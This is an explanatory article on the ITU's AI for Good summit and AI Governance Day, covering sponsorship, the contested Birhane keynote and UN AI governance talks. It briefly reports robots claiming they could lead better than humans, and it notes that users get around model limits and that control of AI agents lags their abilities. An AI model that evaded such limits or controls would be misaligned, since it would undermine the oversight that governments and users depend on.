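# The ITU's AI for Good Global Summit and its AI Governance Day

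## What the summit is, how it began and how it is run

AI for Good is a United Nations programme on artificial intelligence. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, has run it since 2017. Its main event is the AI for Good Global Summit, a yearly gathering in Geneva where officials, companies, researchers and UN agencies give talks, show AI products and hold workshops. The common theme is how AI could help meet the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals ranging from ending hunger to climate action that UN member states set in 2015 and aim to reach by 2030. The ITU added a day of policy talks, AI Governance Day, in 2024. In July 2026, the summit ran back-to-back with the UN General Assembly's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

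### The agency behind the summit

The ITU is older than the UN. Governments founded it in 1865, in the age of the telegraph. It has 194 member states and, unusually for a UN agency, more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organizations as members. It works through three sectors. The radiocommunication sector coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits between countries. The development sector helps poorer countries build networks and digital services. The standardization sector, ITU-T, writes the technical standards that let equipment from different makers work together. Its secretariat, the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau, organizes AI for Good. The ITU calls its standards Recommendations, and companies and governments don't have to follow them unless a country has written them into law.

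Member states have final authority over the ITU, and they meet every four years at the Plenipotentiary Conference to elect its leaders and set its plans. Between conferences, a Council of 48 member states governs (ITU, 2026). The latest conference ended in Doha on 27 November 2026. Delegations from 179 states made AI standards for security and interoperability one of their priorities for the next four years, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. They also re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American Secretary-General, with 164 of 173 votes. She ran unopposed, as Telecompaper reported in *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*.

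The ITU's *About us* page for AI for Good traces the programme's mandate to Resolution 214, which the conference passed in Bucharest in 2022. Staff and outside partners had already built the summit, which first took place in 2017.

### How the first summit came about

The main outside partner was the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that runs prize competitions. It had set up the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a 5-million-dollar contest for teams that use AI on social problems such as malaria and depression. In an article that the ITU published around 2019, XPRIZE wrote that the two organizations had joined up three years earlier "to co-create and launch" the summit. They complemented each other, since XPRIZE had contestants and AI contacts, while the ITU had a hall in Geneva and ties to nearly every government.

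Houlin Zhao, then the ITU's Secretary-General, sent out the invitation, *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), on 20 April 2017. Zhao offered governments, companies and charities a "neutral platform" on which to discuss AI's technical, social and ethical problems. Entry was free, but seats were limited, and ITU members, invited experts and partners' guests had priority. At the opening on 7 June, Zhao emphasised encouragement, and the ITU's release that day, *AI for Good Global Summit welcomes “new frontier” for sustainable development* (2017), quoted Zhao as saying the event would help UN agencies work with industry and academics to "promote AI innovation". The summit has combined promotion and scrutiny of AI ever since, though its founding documents emphasise promotion.

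The three days alternated between plenary talks and 16 "breakthrough groups" on subjects from ending hunger to smart cities, each of which brought proposals back to the plenary. More than 500 people attended, according to the ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017). Robert Kirkpatrick of UN Global Pulse, the UN's data laboratory, suggested a global fund to pay for AI research and spread proven open-source tools among the most vulnerable.

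Sources differ on who founded the summit. The ITU's *Steering Committee* page for the event names three founders: Amir Banifatemi, who led the AI XPRIZE; Reinhard Scholl, deputy director of the Standardization Bureau; and Stephen Ibaraki, an investor and chair of REDDS Capital. Banifatemi's biography in the ITU's *AI for Good Brain Trust* describes him as a co-founder of the "AI for Good movement". The ITU's staff page calls Frederic Werner, its head of strategic engagement, a "co-creator", and GZERO Media's *How AI for Good is tackling the digital divide* calls him a "co-founder". IT World Canada's *The summit of AI for social good* calls Ibaraki the founder, but its writer, Dave O'Leary, was a managing partner at REDDS.

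The accounts also differ slightly on dates. AI Commons' *AI For Good Global Summit 2017*, an unsigned first-person account by someone who chaired the summit's design, puts the decisive meeting between XPRIZE and ITU leaders in early 2016. O'Leary writes that Ibaraki first met the ITU on the subject in May 2016 and introduced XPRIZE later. The steering committee's membership is the best evidence here because it does not depend on anyone's later memory, and it suggests a joint effort. Nobody in these accounts calls Scholl a founder, although Zhao's invitation listed Scholl as the contact.

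### The editions since 2017

The ITU announced that Zhao wanted participants in the second summit, in May 2018, to "identify practical applications of AI". The Association for Computing Machinery, a learned society for computing, joined as a partner, and the number of UN partners rose to 32. IP-Watch (2018) reported that the UN chiefs' opening speeches showed a growing interest in using AI for health and agriculture. The summit produced 35 project proposals, and the ITU said the exercise had put AI developers in touch with public and private decision-makers.

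A third summit followed in 2019. When the pandemic began in early 2020, the ITU moved AI for Good online and ran it as a year-round series of events. In 2022 it added a networking and video site, the Neural Network. The summit returned to Geneva in July 2023 and has since grown from two days to four.

The recent attendance figures below are the ITU's own. The 2024 figures come from *AI for Good Global Summit Snapshot 2024* (ITU, 2024), which the agency wrote with the consultancy Deloitte. The 2025 figures come from a closing release (ITU, 2025), and the 2026 figures from *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (ITU, 2026).

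| Edition | Format | Attendance | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 June 2017 | Geneva | Over 500, plus 5,000 webcast connections | Proposals from 16 groups |
| 15–17 May 2018 | Geneva | – | 35 project proposals; a working group on AI for health |
| 28–31 May 2019 | Geneva | – | A working group on AI for driving |
| 2020–2022 | Online | – | Year-round talks; the Neural Network |
| 6–7 July 2023 | Geneva | – | Return to an in-person summit |
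| 30–31 May 2024 | Geneva, after AI Governance Day on 29 May | Over 5,000 from 147 countries | AI for Good Impact Initiative; joint standards work on watermarks and deepfakes |
| 8–11 July 2025 | Geneva | Over 11,000 from 169 countries, WSIS event included | Food systems initiative; database of AI standards |
| 7–10 July 2026 | Geneva | Over 12,000 from 177 countries, WSIS Forum included | First meeting of the Global Commission; a working group on AI agents |

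In March 2026 the ITU announced "the seventh AI for Good Global Summit" in *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026). It did not explain the number, which seems low for an event that has taken place every year since 2017. The count comes to seven if one includes only the summits in Geneva, three before the pandemic and four since 2023.

The ITU's attendance totals of 11,000 for 2025 and 12,000 for July 2026 cover both the summit and the WSIS Forum, a yearly UN meeting on digital development that follows up the World Summit on the Information Society of 2003 and 2005. The ITU presented its 2024 figure of 5,000 as the summit's own. Attendance therefore appears to have more than doubled in two years, but an unknown part of that growth comes from including the WSIS Forum in the count. The number of people who came for AI for Good alone in 2026 could be well below 12,000.

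Women made up a third of participants in 2017 and 43 percent in 2024. The 2024 summit had more than 700 speakers, about one for every seven people who attended in person.

Online totals are weaker still. The ITU claims over 37,000 "active contributors" in more than 180 countries. In 2024 it reported 35,000 Neural Network users in 103 countries. The two figures probably measure different things, since otherwise the community would have spread to some 77 more countries while gaining only about 2,000 people. Neither figure measures how many people log in, watch a talk or find a collaborator. Claims about the summit's wider reach can be even less credible. O'Leary wrote that the 2017 event was "meaningfully impacting 7.2 billion" people, nearly everyone alive. The ITU's own estimate for press coverage of the same event was 100 million.

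### Who does the work, and what happens in the week

The ITU organizes the summit and handles the daily work, Switzerland co-convenes it, and more than 50 UN bodies lend their names and sometimes their staff. Werner is chief of strategy and operations for AI for Good, which has a team of about 25 people. Roughly half of them work on communications, websites, logistics, sponsorship or membership. Others run the robotics contest, the readiness studies and the ITU's links with universities.

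Switzerland's role is less clear. Albert Rösti, the federal councillor in charge of communications, spoke for the country in 2026, and the ITU promised special exhibits of Swiss inventions, but its announcements did not explain what a co-convener has to do. The number of UN partners has grown from ten in Zhao's invitation and 20 on opening day to over 40 in 2024 and over 50 since. Some do substantial work. The Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Food Programme and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, for example, started the 2025 food systems initiative with the ITU. The total does not distinguish partners like these from those that contribute little.

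The ITU (2026) scheduled the Global Dialogue for 6 and 7 July 2026. The WSIS Forum was to run alongside both the Dialogue and the summit until 10 July. The summit was to begin on 7 July with "Day Zero", a day of demonstrations, workshops and startup contests at the Palexpo convention centre, and its main stage was to open the next morning. Around the stage, the organizers planned a 20,000-square-metre exhibition with more than 200 demonstrations, from disaster-response systems to brain-computer interfaces. They also planned a track on quantum technologies, named Quantum for Good.

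This was also the first summit to charge a participation fee. Governments, UN agencies, civil society organizations and people under 18 still got in free, and ITU-member companies and universities paid less. The exemptions make it easier for the groups a UN event most needs to attend, but they don't cover flights to Geneva or hotels there.

A new body, the AI for Good Global Commission, also met at the summit. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the head of the software company Salesforce, Marc Benioff, co-chair it, and Bogdan-Martin is vice-chair. According to *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (Davison, 2026), its task is to define practical ways to strengthen trust in AI and widen access to it. At the first meeting, the commissioners called for urgent action on both.

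Because all three events are held in one week, a minister can attend them on one trip and a reporter needs only one accreditation. The shared week also makes it harder to tell which results belong to which event. In its closing release for 2026, the ITU reported alongside the AI news that Partner2Connect, a coalition for internet access, had passed its $100 billion target. That achievement belongs to the WSIS side of the week and has little to do with AI for Good.

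### What runs for the rest of the year

The AI Skills Coalition is a partnership that offers free AI courses from outside providers to officials, workers and students, with an emphasis on developing countries. In 2025 the ITU set it a target of training 10,000 people within the year. When the 2026 summit closed, the ITU announced three new partners but did not say how many people had been trained. A course programme is best measured by how many people finish and, preferably, by what they learned to do.

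The Robotics for Good Youth Challenge is a contest in which young people build and program robots for tasks such as disaster response. It reaches more than 40 countries and holds its final at the summit. The children's area in Geneva is much smaller. Eleven partners ran nine workshops there in 2024 for 300 participants, including adults.

The Innovation Factory is a pitching competition for startups that also offers mentoring and introductions to investors. In 2024, a year-long search produced four finalists, who each pitched on stage for four minutes. Stemuli, an American company that teaches school subjects and job skills through an AI-driven game, won. Digital Watch's *AI for Good Innovation Factory Grand Finale 2025* records that the judges at the 2025 final included both Seizo Onoe, the director of the Standardization Bureau, and Amazon's chief technology officer. Judges this senior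 can make useful introductions for a young company, which may be worth more than the prize.

The ITU also collects descriptions of AI projects under the heading Innovate for Impact. In 2024 it received 219 submissions from 38 countries, checked them for clarity, justification and fit with its aims, and published 40 in an interim collection. A separate tally listed nearly 400 AI projects across the UN system, twice as many as the year before. UN agencies were taking up AI quickly, but the tally is not evidence that the summit caused this growth, and it can include projects that have not yet helped anybody.

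The AI readiness studies examine what a country needs before AI becomes useful there. For an interim report in 2024, the ITU examined 16 cases in transport, farming, health and disaster management and identified seven factors, including open data, access to research, computing capacity, a community of open-source developers and safe settings for testing models. The AI for Good Lab now helps governments assess their readiness and plan for the gaps. The ITU called the analysis preliminary, and although 16 cases are enough for a sensible checklist, they are too few to show which factor matters most.

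Money for putting projects into use is scarce. The ITU launched the AI for Good Impact Initiative in 2024 to spread promising systems across every region and all 17 UN Sustainable Development Goals. It started with commitments of just over 2 million dollars, or about 120,000 dollars for each goal, which is enough for a pilot but well short of a national rollout. The initiative also asks companies for computing time and data, which may help more than the money.

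It is harder to establish whether the technologies shown in Geneva reach the people they are meant for. Visitors in 2024 saw a headset that guides blind people with vibrations, which its makers expected to sell from early 2025, and a device that turns a paralysed patient's muscle signals into speech. The ITU described both in its snapshot of that year, when it was too soon to know what would become of them. In its closing releases for 2025 and 2026, it announced new initiatives and prizes but did not follow up on earlier exhibits or winners. The Innovation Factory had only four finalists in 2024, so a yearly list of past finalists, with their customers and the countries where their products are in use, would be short and would answer much of the question.

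## Speakers, sponsors and the dispute over a 2025 keynote

The ITU invites some of the summit's speakers directly and takes applications for others. In January 2026, Seizo Onoe sent out an ITU circular, *AI for Good Global Summit 2026* (2026), asking "interested stakeholders" to propose speakers by 15 March. The ITU also promised heads of state and government a chance to address the 2026 audience and offered senior officials seats on panels. Companies and other organizations can buy a sponsorship package that includes time on stage.

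Onoe did not say who chooses among the proposals or how many places are open to applicants, though the circular refers them to separate guidelines.

### What sponsors buy

The ITU listed its 2025 prices in the ITU's *2025 AI for Good Global Summit Sponsorships Exhibition brochure*.

| Package | Fee (Swiss francs) | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 250,000 | A showcase on the Centre Stage, a talk on a smaller stage, a welcome address at the speakers' reception, two seats at the AI governance lunch and one at a lunch with UN leaders |
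| Gold | 150,000 | A talk on a smaller stage and one seat at the governance lunch |
| Gala dinner | 130,000 | A welcome address and a ten-minute presentation to up to 250 guests |
| Innovation Factory final | 100,000 | An opening address and a place on the judging panel |
| Networking lunch | 40,000 or 60,000 | A 20-minute talk on a smaller stage, or a welcome address in a private room |
| Workshop | From 35,000 | Two hours that the sponsor designs and leads |
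| Ready-made exhibition stand | 4,800 to 15,800 | Two to nine square metres of floor |

A Diamond sponsor pays to appear on the Centre Stage, the main stage, where the invited keynote speakers also appear. The seat on the Innovation Factory panel is harder to defend, because startups enter that contest to have their work judged on its merits, and one of the judges may be there because their employer paid.

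Prices have risen quickly. The ITU's *AI for Good sponsorship brochure 2023* listed the top package at 200,000 francs and the next at 75,000, with a 25 percent discount for ITU members on the larger packages. Members seem to have kept the discount, since China Telecom and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, each paid 187,500 francs in 2025, exactly three-quarters of the 250,000-franc Diamond price.

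### Who pays, and what the accounts leave out

Those two sums come from the ITU's *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2025* (2026), which lists each cash payment with its payer and a brief description of its purpose. The entries for the 2025 summit add up to about 2.8 million francs, more than half of the ITU's sponsorship income that year. About two-thirds of the money came from companies.

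The Swiss foreign ministry paid the most, 260,000 francs, followed by the law firm DLA Piper with 250,000. Microsoft paid 180,000, Amazon Web Services 75,000, Cisco 60,000 and Alibaba's research academy 50,000. Huawei's Swiss branch paid 45,000 for a lunch on AI standards. China's three state-owned telecom operators together paid 544,500 francs, more than Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and IBM combined, though critics of the summit mostly talk about American technology companies.

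This is a fair amount of disclosure, and more than the ITU gave a year earlier. Its *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2024* (2025) lists who paid but not what for, so readers can't tell how much went to the summit. The 2025 list still has gaps. It covers only cash. A few entries say what the sponsor bought, such as the South Korean science ministry's Gold sponsorship, but most name only the event, so readers usually can't tell which package a sponsor chose or which speaking slots came with it. Japan's communications ministry was a Gold sponsor in 2025, according to the ITU, yet no entry shows it paying for the summit. Salesforce appears on lists of the summit's sponsors but has no entry at all, though the ITU's 2025 programme included an interview with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff.

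The list also covers only income, so it can't show whether the summit makes or loses money. The external auditor's report on the 2025 accounts might help, but the ITU (2026) restricts it to people with a member's login. According to its auditor, the ITU as a whole ran a deficit of 27.9 million francs in 2024, mostly because it wrote off project costs. Summit sponsorship is small next to that, though an agency in deficit has a reason to keep its sponsors happy.

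### The robots and Sam Altman

Nine humanoid robots, accompanied by some of their makers, took questions from reporters at a press conference on 7 July 2023, the last day of that year's summit. Sophia, a robot built by Hanson Robotics, said humanoid robots could lead more efficiently and effectively than people. After its creator disagreed, Sophia gave a milder answer about humans and machines working together. Grace, a health-care robot, said it would help people without replacing any jobs. When a reporter asked Ameca whether it would rebel against its creator, it replied that the creator had been "nothing but kind to me". Ai-Da, a robot that makes art, spoke in favour of regulating some AI, while Desdemona, a robot singer, spoke against limits.

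The Associated Press reported that the organizers did not specify how much of these answers people had scripted, and described awkward pauses and inconsistent replies. Reuters noted that many of the robots had recently received generative AI, which composes replies on the spot, while Hanson Robotics acknowledged on its website that its writers scripted some of Sophia's lines.

The answers are close to worthless as evidence about AI. Either a writer composed them or a language model produced plausible text, and in both cases a promise not to rebel is no guide to how a machine would behave. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, had made a similar complaint about Sophia in 2018, writing that it was to AI "as prestidigitation is to real magic". The press conference was presumably meant to attract publicity, and it got the summit into newspapers around the world.

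The 2024 summit had a more useful exchange on 30 May, when Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, interviewed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, by video link. *The Atlantic* had announced a commercial partnership with OpenAI the day before, but Thompson's questions were not soft. Asked about the first big effects of AI, Altman said he expected productivity gains and named cybersecurity as a likely early problem.

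Thompson then turned to interpretability, the effort to work out what goes on inside an AI model. "We certainly have not solved interpretability," Altman said. Thompson asked whether that was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models. Altman replied that people generally considered the systems safe and robust. He compared them to the human brain, saying that people can follow rules and explain their reasoning even though nobody understands the brain neuron by neuron.

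The comparison is weaker than it sounds because people have thousands of years of experience with one another and very little with large AI models, and a model's explanation of its own reasoning may be wrong. On inequality, Altman expected AI to require some change to the social contract and the structure of society to be open to debate, but he offered no plan for who would decide or who would pay. Still, a journalist asking follow-up questions got the head of a leading AI company to concede an important point about safety in front of a UN audience, which is unlikely to happen at a paid showcase.

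### Abeba Birhane's keynote

Abeba Birhane is a cognitive scientist who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The ITU had invited her every year to take part in a fireside chat, and she had declined. She accepted in 2025 because the ITU offered her a keynote, she said in *AI for good, with caveats* (Goudarzi, 2025), an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

Her keynote was titled "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism". Technosolutionism is the belief that technology can fix social problems. She sent the organizers an abstract more than a month ahead and her slides a week ahead, according to Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*. The abstract in the ITU's programme refers to "tech monopolies", so the organizers had good reason to expect criticism of large companies.

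On the morning of 8 July, about two hours before the talk, organizers told Birhane that they had flagged it and that she could either change the slides or hold a fireside chat without visuals. They went through the slides with her one by one. Birhane took out mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel, changed "genocide" to "war crimes", and removed a slide about Meta's alleged use of pirated data. She refused to remove a slide headed "No AI for War Crimes", which carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organizers wanted her to remove it or add hundreds of other logos so that it no longer singled out those five companies. They told her to withdraw, then changed their minds about ten minutes later. Birhane suspects they did so because another speaker, who happened to be in the room, had mentioned going to *The New York Times*.

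Birhane gave the talk with that slide in it. The remaining content was still highly critical. According to Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025), she argued that some companies sell "AI-powered" products that depend on hidden human labour, and that welfare-allocation algorithms harm marginalized people wherever governments use them. Her slides, *AI for Social Good* (Birhane, 2025), also covered slow progress on the SDGs and AI tools that fall short of their makers' claims.

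Afterwards, Birhane published the original and altered slides side by side. She also noted that the online recording lacks the first five or six minutes of her talk, for which the organizers gave no reason. Jefford (2025) reported the story in Geneva's *Daily Brief* within two days. According to Computer Says Maybe's *Abeba Birhane*, she was later invited to give the uncut version at MozFest.

The ITU replied that every speaker was free to give "personal viewpoints" on technology's role in society. Coda Story published the reply with a shortened version of Birhane's account and noted that the ITU did not deny demanding the cuts. Birhane told Coda that nobody from the ITU had contacted her and that she had received no apology.

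Birhane's account of what happened is convincing because it is detailed, the two slide decks support it, and the ITU had every chance to contradict it. The ITU's motive is less certain. Birhane concluded that it wanted to protect business. Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco together paid 315,000 francs for that summit, and Google gave the ITU another 786,136 for an AI skills project. But neither Meta nor Palantir appears on the ITU's list of payers for 2025, and protecting sponsors doesn't explain why the organizers objected to the word "Palestine". A UN agency that depends on 194 governments may just not want speakers to accuse a member state or a company by name. That would still be a bad rule for an event about the social effects of AI, and the organizers could have raised it during the week they had the slides.

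### Industry influence, hype and paternalism

Birhane also used the event website to sort the 82 speakers on the 2025 Centre Stage by affiliation. She found 37 from industry (45 percent), five from academia and three from civil society. The arithmetic is right and the method is easy to repeat, although affiliation is a rough guide to what someone will say. The count also leaves out the smaller stages. The ITU advertised more than 450 speakers that year, so the Centre Stage had fewer than a fifth of them.

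Even so, industry seems to have had a much larger share of the main stage than of the audience, and academics and civil society a much smaller share. According to the ITU's brochure, companies and startups made up 28 percent of participants in 2024, academics 14 percent and non-profits 9 percent. The comparison is approximate because the years and categories for speakers and participants don't match exactly.

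Other critics object to the companies taking part at all. In an undated open letter, *No AI for Atrocity Crimes; No Safe Space for Complicit Tech Companies*, AI scholars and human rights advocates urged the UN to stop legitimizing an industry they accused of enabling war crimes.

The organizers' case begins with the small number of companies that build and control the most capable AI systems. Governments can hardly set terms for these companies without talking to them, and officials from small countries may have few other chances to do so. A UN agency can host those talks as a neutral party. In the ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2024 brochure*, Doreen Bogdan-Martin promised voices "representing a diversity of interests". A year later, in GZERO Media's *AI for Good depends on global cooperation, says ITU's Doreen Bogdan-Martin*, she wanted all voices at the table, "not just the loudest".

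This is a good argument for inviting companies, and the Altman interview shows how it can work. The argument doesn't justify selling companies places on the main stage or softening a critic's talk about them. The summit does include other critics. The session right after Birhane's was about the hidden costs of AI agents, and the ITU's brochure listed Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal, a prominent critic of the industry, among its speakers.

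The charge of hype also has good support. Birhane complained to Goudarzi that the summit's organisers boast of attendance, sponsorships and numbers of apps when they should measure whether lives improve. The ITU's 2025 brochure supports her complaint. In it, the ITU claimed a media reach of more than two billion and promoted "effortless AI-powered houseplant care" alongside a tool for diagnosing tuberculosis. Some exhibits are plainly worthwhile, including prosthetic arms and equipment for rehabilitation after injury, but visitors get little help in telling a tested medical device from a gadget.

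Payal Arora, an anthropologist who studies how people in poorer countries use digital technology, has accused AI for Good of paternalism towards the Global South. The worry is that experts and companies from rich countries decide what poorer countries need and treat the people there as recipients. Attendance figures lend this some support. In 2024, 62 percent of participants came from Europe, 5 percent from Africa and 4 percent from Latin America and the Caribbean. Geneva's location and travel costs explain part of the gap, but people who don't attend have little say in the programme.

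The question came up at the 2026 summit. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that someone on stage asked Annalena Baerbock, the president of the UN General Assembly, how poorer countries could get more than "a performative seat at the table". Baerbock began by conceding that the UN is only the sum of its member states. Low attendance doesn't prove, however, that the projects on show ignore local needs. To establish that, one would have to find out who chose the problem each project tries to solve and whether its intended users had asked for help with it.

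### What changed in 2026

The ITU advertised more than 1,000 speakers for 2026, about twice the 2025 figure, and took proposals through Onoe's open call. Neither fact shows whether the mix of speakers on the Centre Stage changed, but repeating Birhane's count on the 2026 programme would be a quick way to check. The ITU's invitation and call for speakers contained no rule on when organizers may ask for changes to a talk. Microsoft was again a Diamond sponsor, now joined by the Technology Innovation Institute.

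Access to the main stage became more expensive for visitors who weren't exempt from the new participation fee. A free pass covered the Centre Stage in 2025, but in 2026 the ITU reserved that stage for holders of premium passes. The basic Discovery Pass covered the exhibition and demonstrations. It cost 50 francs, and the next pass up cost 890, according to Geneva Tourism's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*.

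The ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission also drew complaints about who was represented. In the *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (ECNL, 2026), more than 30 organizations, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, objected to the "apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation" among its members. They asked the ITU for places on the Commission and a meeting in Geneva that week.

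## AI Governance Day and the UN talks that followed

The ITU held its first AI Governance Day in Geneva on 29 May 2024, the day before that year's summit opened. Governments had already agreed on many statements of principle about AI, and some had begun to write rules. China had set up a registry of algorithms, the US president had issued an executive order, and the EU's AI Act was about to enter into force. The day's subtitle was "From Principles to Implementation", and its purpose was to discuss how such rules could work in practice.

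### How the day ran

According to the ITU's *AI Governance Day* (2024), participants received briefing notes about two weeks before the event, which independent experts had helped prepare. The notes covered who was making rules for AI, how to put those rules into practice, and how to win people's trust and give poorer countries a say.

The morning was closed to the public. About 200 senior people attended, by invitation or by buying a Leaders Pass. They could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. After an opinion poll, a panel and a video link to a UN advisory body in Singapore, they split into 20 tables of ten. Each table had ministers or regulators, UN staff, people from companies, universities or civil society, an expert adviser and a note-taker. Participants wrote useful or new ideas on about 150 cards, discussed the results together and then took the same poll again.

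Some of the ideas were far-reaching, such as an international AI governance agency, taxes on computing power and outside bodies to certify AI models. The ITU merged the cards without names, so readers can't tell whether a minister or a campaigner suggested the tax, or whether anyone else at the table liked it. Anonymity probably made people more frank, but it also took away most of the proposals' political weight.

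In the poll, participants said how far they agreed with ten statements, five about AI in general and five about governing it. The ITU's programme included the question "Did opinions change?", but the ITU published the answers only as before-and-after charts and did not discuss them in its written account.

Doreen Bogdan-Martin also told attendees that about 85 percent of the member states that responded to an ITU survey had no AI regulations or policies. The ITU did not say how many had responded, so the percentage can't be converted into a number of countries. Its foreword to the report mentions only regulations, which is a different claim because a country can have an AI policy without an AI law. The survey supports the more modest conclusion that most countries had not yet legislated on AI, which Scholl also drew in *Key findings on the state of global AI Governance*.

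The afternoon was public and streamed online. Officials from the Council of Europe, the European Commission, the United States, China, Japan and South Korea described their approaches. Speakers on a later panel disagreed about AI safety institutes, the bodies some governments have set up to study and test advanced AI. Niraj Verma, of India's telecommunications department, liked the idea because an institute could give startups guidelines. Emma Theofelus, Namibia's information minister, objected that the name "already presumes that there's some threat". Namibia has only about three million people, and a country that size may find it more practical to give the work to an existing institution.

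AI Governance Day had no binding authority. Participants did not negotiate a treaty or declaration, and the ITU's report carries a disclaimer that its conclusions do not necessarily reflect the views of the ITU or its members.

### The panel on safety and risk

Amir Banifatemi moderated the afternoon's half-hour panel on AI safety. The panelists were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence and a US science envoy for AI; Lane Dilg, OpenAI's head of strategic partnerships; and Hakim Hacid of the Technology Innovation Institute.

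Russell wanted AI to meet standards like those in other dangerous industries. A manufacturer needs an airworthiness certificate before it can sell an aircraft, and a drug company has to run clinical trials before it can sell a medicine. He acknowledged that similar standards would be hard to apply to AI because the inner workings of today's large models are opaque. He thought trying to write down a complete and correct objective for an AI system was hopeless, and he considered training language models to imitate people even worse. His own research is on "assistance games", in which the AI does not know what people want. The idea is that this uncertainty gives it a reason to ask and to accept correction.

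Dilg called innovation and safety "inextricably intertwined". She said OpenAI releases its models in stages to gather feedback and prepare. She also pointed to the company's new safety and security committee and its use of C2PA, a technical standard for recording where an image came from.

These two positions are hard to reconcile. Russell wants a developer to show that a system is safe before releasing it, while OpenAI relies partly on the release to find out whether it is safe. Staged release is a sensible way to discover faults that do limited damage and that a developer can fix, but a poor way to discover one that causes a catastrophe, which was Russell's concern. He reminded the audience of Chernobyl, which he said "ended up wiping out the global nuclear industry". The accident did lasting damage to the industry, but Russell's claim is an exaggeration, since many countries still run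 reactors and some are building more.

Chowdhury wanted people to consider how a model is used and the institutions around it, not just the model itself. She recommended independent testing and existing risk-management frameworks, such as the one from the US standards institute NIST. She called red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, "an inexact science", and said nobody knows how many testers are enough or when they have finished. This is a problem for both Russell and Dilg, because a safety certificate can't be more reliable than the test it is based on.

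Hacid said a safe system has to match human values, which are difficult to define, and he asked for patience while safety research matured. Russell was "cautiously optimistic" but more concerned about time, because he thought the world was in a race between learning to control AI and building artificial general intelligence. He also wanted companies to spend much more on safety research, since he thought universities and governments had tiny resources by comparison.

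### Rules that nobody can check

In its briefing notes, the ITU described an "AI governance paradox": law lags behind technology, as people often complain, but technology also lags behind law, because regulators want things that nobody has the tools to verify.

The notes gave examples from every stage of an AI system's life. A law can require fairness, but developers lack clear methods for defining it and building it in. People can't easily find out whether a company trained a model on their data. Evaluators have no comprehensive, reliable way to test a model's safety, and users can get around the limits developers place on its outputs. AI-generated text or images without a watermark are hard to detect.

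This seems right. If nobody can check whether a company complies with a rule, a careless company can claim to comply without bearing the costs that a careful one does. Governments that want enforceable AI laws therefore have to pay for research on testing as well as for lawyers.

The notes presented compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI, as a more promising target for regulation. Training a leading model takes months in a data centre full of specialized chips, which is easier for a government to detect than data or an algorithm. Cloud companies could keep records for regulators, check what their customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. According to the notes, however, methods for verifying whether someone is training a large model were at an early stage, and many smaller models run on ordinary hardware. Several of the cloud companies listed in the notes,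 including Google, Meta and Microsoft, also develop AI, so they would be policing their competitors and would need outside oversight themselves.

### The 2025 Dialogue and its ten points

The ITU renamed the event the AI Governance Dialogue for 2025 and held it on 10 July, during the summit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, describes ministers joining "more than ten thousand stakeholders", but that figure is roughly the attendance for the whole summit week. The invitation-only part was a two-hour lunch for 200 guests.

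The co-chairs were Majed Al Mesmar, who heads the telecoms regulator of the United Arab Emirates, and Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI. Their summary, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025), sets out ten points. The co-chairs asked for practical measures instead of declarations, a say for all countries, transparency about how AI systems are built, and help for countries that lack skills and money. They also covered energy and water use, technical standards, and risk assessments for large models.

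The co-chairs' ten points are hard to object to, partly because they don't specify who should do what, or by when. Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, made more specific proposals. According to the ITU, he complained that there were more food-safety rules for dumplings than rules for AI. He wanted developers to register generative models with the government and pass a safety assessment before release, and he wanted clear watermarks on AI-generated content. He said China was already doing both. The ten points included neither proposal.

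The ITU later offered the ten points to the UN as material for a new forum, which the General Assembly had by then created.

### How the UN built its own forum

The idea for that forum had already come up at AI Governance Day. Carme Artigas, co-chair of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, told the morning session from Singapore that the body thought the world needed, among other things, reliable scientific information for policymakers and a regular dialogue to connect existing governance efforts. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said a summit that September could write AI governance into a "global digital compact".

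UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, committing to a scientific panel and a dialogue. Negotiating the details took most of a year. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in July and August 2025* (2025) dates the fourth and final draft to 17 July 2025. The draft provided for a panel of 40 independent people, elected by the General Assembly, that would write a yearly report. It also provided for a yearly dialogue open to governments and others. The Assembly passed the resolution in August. Clause 6 placed the dialogue's first session alongside the AI for Good summit in Geneva.

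The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had more than 2,600 candidates for its 40 places. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The Panel published a preliminary report about a week before the Dialogue. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the Panel's finding that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. The Panel also found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The ITU's briefing notes had described much the same lag two years earlier.

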